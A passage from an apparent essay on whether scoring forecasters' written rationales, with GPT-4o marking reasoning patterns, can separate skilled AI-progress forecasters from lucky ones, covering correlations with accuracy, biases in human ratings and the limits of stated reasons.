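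The weights are hard to interpret individually because each shows what a pattern adds once the others are known. Calling an outcome inevitable is nearly the same as expressing extreme confidence, yet the two have weights of opposite sign. Causal reasoning has a small negative weight, although no analytical pattern was associated with lower accuracy on its own. Causal reasoning appeared in 77% of rationales, so it does little to separate good forecasters from bad ones. This limits the method's use for detecting epistemic luck, because a grader looking for luck most needs to know whether the cause given in the rationale was at work.

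The individual marks also depend on the prompt. When GPT-4o marked one pattern at a time, it found clear evidence of a mismatch between the forecast and the explanation in 497 of 500 rationales. It did not do so when it marked all sixty patterns together, presumably because it could compare related definitions. The composite score is more stable. Composite scores from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had similar correlations with accuracy, 0.15 for single forecasts and 0.54 for forecasters.

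GPT-4o also saw the forecast, and the pattern with the largest positive weight is about whether the forecast fits the rationale. Programs that analyse only the words of the rationale can't check this. Some of the markers' advantage may therefore come from GPT-4o's access to the forecast rather than from a better reading of the rationale.

### A screen for lucky winners

Karvetski and colleagues sorted rationales and forecasters into nine equal groups by composite score. The table shows how much average accuracy rose from the lowest group to the highest in each third.

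| | Lowest third | Middle third | Highest third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single forecasts (result against the crowd) | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Forecasters (standardised accuracy) | 0.24 | 0.12 | 0.08 |

The scores are better at identifying weak reasoners than the best ones. One likely reason is that people reason badly in a few common ways that are easy to recognise in writing, such as ignoring past cases. The best forecasters may differ from good ones in what they know about a particular question, which scores based on general patterns of reasoning can't measure.

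Explanation scores can help identify forecasters who succeeded by luck. If someone has an impressive record of forecasting AI but consistently low scores for their explanations, readers have a reason to doubt that the success will continue. A high score is much weaker evidence that the success was deserved.

If scores and accuracy were normally distributed with a correlation of 0.5, about one in six forecasters with scores in the lowest ninth would still be more accurate than average. A low score should prompt someone to read the rationales, but it shouldn't be enough on its own to dismiss the forecaster.

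A screen is useful only if it adds information beyond the track record. A forecaster's accuracy in the previous season of the tournament correlated 0.70 with current accuracy, compared with 0.55 for the markers. For single forecasts, the markers did slightly better, at 0.16 against 0.13. The 0.55 is inflated, however, because the composite behind it also included how many questions each person had answered, and the accuracy measure gave more weight to people who answered more.

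Karvetski and colleagues compared these predictors one at a time. For two predictors with correlations r₁ and r₂ with accuracy, and r₁₂ with each other, the combined correlation R is given by

R² = (r₁² + r₂² − 2r₁r₂r₁₂) / (1 − r₁₂²).

If we assume that past accuracy and the markers correlate at 0.5, R is about 0.74, only slightly better than the 0.70 from past accuracy alone. The markers could help more with AI forecasters, whose records are often short or consist of questions that all depended on the same boom.

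The tournament data would allow a more direct test. Researchers could take the forecasters who did best in one season, divide them by the quality of their explanations, and compare the two groups in the next season. If the group with poor explanations declined more, the markers would have identified lucky winners. The published results cover forecasters in general, so they don't show whether the markers work among past winners.

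### Human readers and long explanations

Most people judge explanations by reading them, and human ratings from the tournament's last season show how well this works. Forecasters on a parallel platform rated the usefulness of other people's rationales from 1 to 5, using a checklist of good forecasting practice. The raters had forecast the same questions but did not see the writer's probability. Karvetski and colleagues analysed 58,104 of these ratings, covering 5,190 rationales.

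They also analysed a later experiment by the Forecasting Research Institute in which participants rated how much rationales helped them revise their own forecasts. This table compares the correlations with accuracy in both datasets.

| | Markers | Human ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Tournament, single forecasts | 0.23 | 0.07 |
| Tournament, forecasters | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Later experiment, single forecasts | 0.16 | 0.19 |
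| Later experiment, forecasters | 0.46 | 0.33 |

In the tournament, raters gave much higher ratings to longer rationales. The square root of the word count correlated at 0.62 with the ratings but at −0.03 with the accuracy of single forecasts. Raters also liked rationales full of facts, which tended to accompany better forecasts. But they hardly penalised extreme confidence, which was one of the clearest warning signs of a poor forecast. Two raters' ratings of the same rationales correlated at only 0.33.

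Human raters in the later experiment also preferred longer explanations, although their ratings were slightly better than the markers for single forecasts. The question itself may have mattered, because asking whether an explanation would help someone revise a forecast is closer to asking whether it contains good information than whether it follows a checklist.

A preference for long explanations could affect whom the public trusts about AI. Some of the best-known forecasts, such as *AI 2027* and *Situational Awareness*, are very long. Readers should be careful not to treat the detail as evidence that the forecasts are right.

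### A well-argued false theory

The later experiment also tested whether the markers work on new data. Its questions resolved in the summer of 2025, after GPT-4o's training data ended in October 2023. The outcomes of the original tournament could have been in that training data, much as the analyst who read the AI Digest rationales knew how those forecasts had turned out. Karvetski and colleagues applied the weights from the tournament without refitting them, and the correlations fell only slightly, from 0.19 to 0.16 for single forecasts and from 0.51 to 0.46 for forecasters. GPT-4o's prior exposure to the outcomes therefore can't explain most of the original result.

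However, the markers measure the form of the reasoning, and GPT-4o had no instruction to check whether it was true. Suppose two people give an 80% chance that a benchmark score will pass its mark by December. One cites four years of growth in training computation, explains how more computation improves models, and admits that faulty test problems could hold the score down. The other cites four years of growth in the size of quantum computers, explains how they will speed up training, and admits that engineering problems could cause delays. Both use past data, name a cause, give facts and consider an objection. They could receive the same score, although quantum computers have played no part in recent progress.

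Some of the mistaken arguments in the 2022 existential risk tournament might even have scored higher on these markers than the correct ones. Teams that expected slow progress used a comparison class, earlier failed predictions about AI. The team that expected a smaller GPT-4 reasoned from a specific research result. By contrast, "strong competition between players with deep pockets" is a brief causal claim with no figures, but it predicted spending much better. Finding the most damaging error in Cotra's report took component grading, because her reasoning about algorithmic progress was careful and openly qualified.

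The weights may also suit world politics better than AI. Many questions in the original tournament closed within weeks or months, so forecasters who noticed that little time was left had an advantage. That habit is much less useful for a forecast about 2040. Agreement with a teammate also earned credit, which could be a mistake in a field where whole groups have underestimated progress.

Researchers could fit new weights to AI forecasts, but the resulting score might reward luck. Suppose that AI progress was fast on nearly all the resolved questions, that optimists mostly wrote about causes, and that pessimists mostly cited past cases. The regression would then reward causal arguments and penalise citing past cases, even if the optimists were wrong about the causes. Only questions on which progress was slow could correct for this, as with the AI experts in the 2022 tournament.

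Forecasters can also learn to write explanations in the approved form. The tournament's organisers randomly assigned some people to training in probability, and Karvetski and colleagues compared 214 newcomers who received it with 199 who did not. The trained group used more statistical reasoning and more facts, but the two groups were almost equally accurate (−0.12 and −0.13 on the standardised scale). A larger analysis by Karvetski and colleagues in 2022 found that training was associated with better accuracy. It also found that judging people on how well their rationales followed the guidelines made rationales about 21 words longer but improved accuracy less than half as much as training did.

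If organisers gave prizes for high marker scores, the scores would probably become less informative. Forecasters could add a comparison class and an objection after choosing a number, or have a language model do it for them.

### Are the stated reasons the real ones?

Even a sound explanation may not describe the reasoning that produced the forecast. Karvetski and colleagues (2026) acknowledge that forecasters may leave out reasoning that is hard to put into words, and that some rationales may justify a forecast after the fact.

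Psychologists have long doubted people's accounts of their own thinking. In 2022, Karvetski and colleagues warned that people's later reports of how they made a judgment are a very imperfect guide to what they were thinking. They cited a 1977 paper by Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson.

The tournament provided a small test of such reports. In its fourth year, forecasters ticked a box to say whether they had considered a comparison class. Their answers correlated at only 0.29 with the program's measure of comparison classes in their written explanations, and the program's measure predicted accuracy better, at 0.33 against 0.15. Some forecasters may have ticked the box without using a comparison class, others may have used one without mentioning it, and the program may have missed some that were mentioned. The low correlation shows that at least one of the two measures is poor, but it doesn't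 show what the forecasters were thinking.

A rationale written at the time of a forecast may be better evidence of how someone reached it than a later recollection, such as Cotra's mistaken first account of her revenue forecast. But people can still choose a number by instinct and then look for respectable reasons. A match between the forecast and the rationale can't rule this out, since someone who starts from the number will naturally write reasons that fit it.

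Whether the stated reasons are the real ones may not matter for predicting accuracy. Someone who can cite a relevant past frequency probably knows more about the question than someone who can't, even if their forecast came from instinct, so the markers could still identify weak forecasters. But a grader who wants to know whether a success was epistemic luck needs the reasons that actually produced the forecast, because the forecaster will rely on those next time.

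An experiment could give better evidence of what forecasts depend on than reading the rationales does. Organisers could ask forecasters for a probability and a rationale, then show a random half of them reliable new data suggesting that training computation will grow more slowly than expected. If the people who cited computation for their high forecasts really relied on it, the data should lower their forecasts more than those of people who gave other reasons. If everyone's forecasts fell by the same amount, or nobody's moved, the rationales would be a poor guide to what the forecasts depended on. The test works best for groups, since one person's forecast might stay the same for other reasons, such as distrust of the data.
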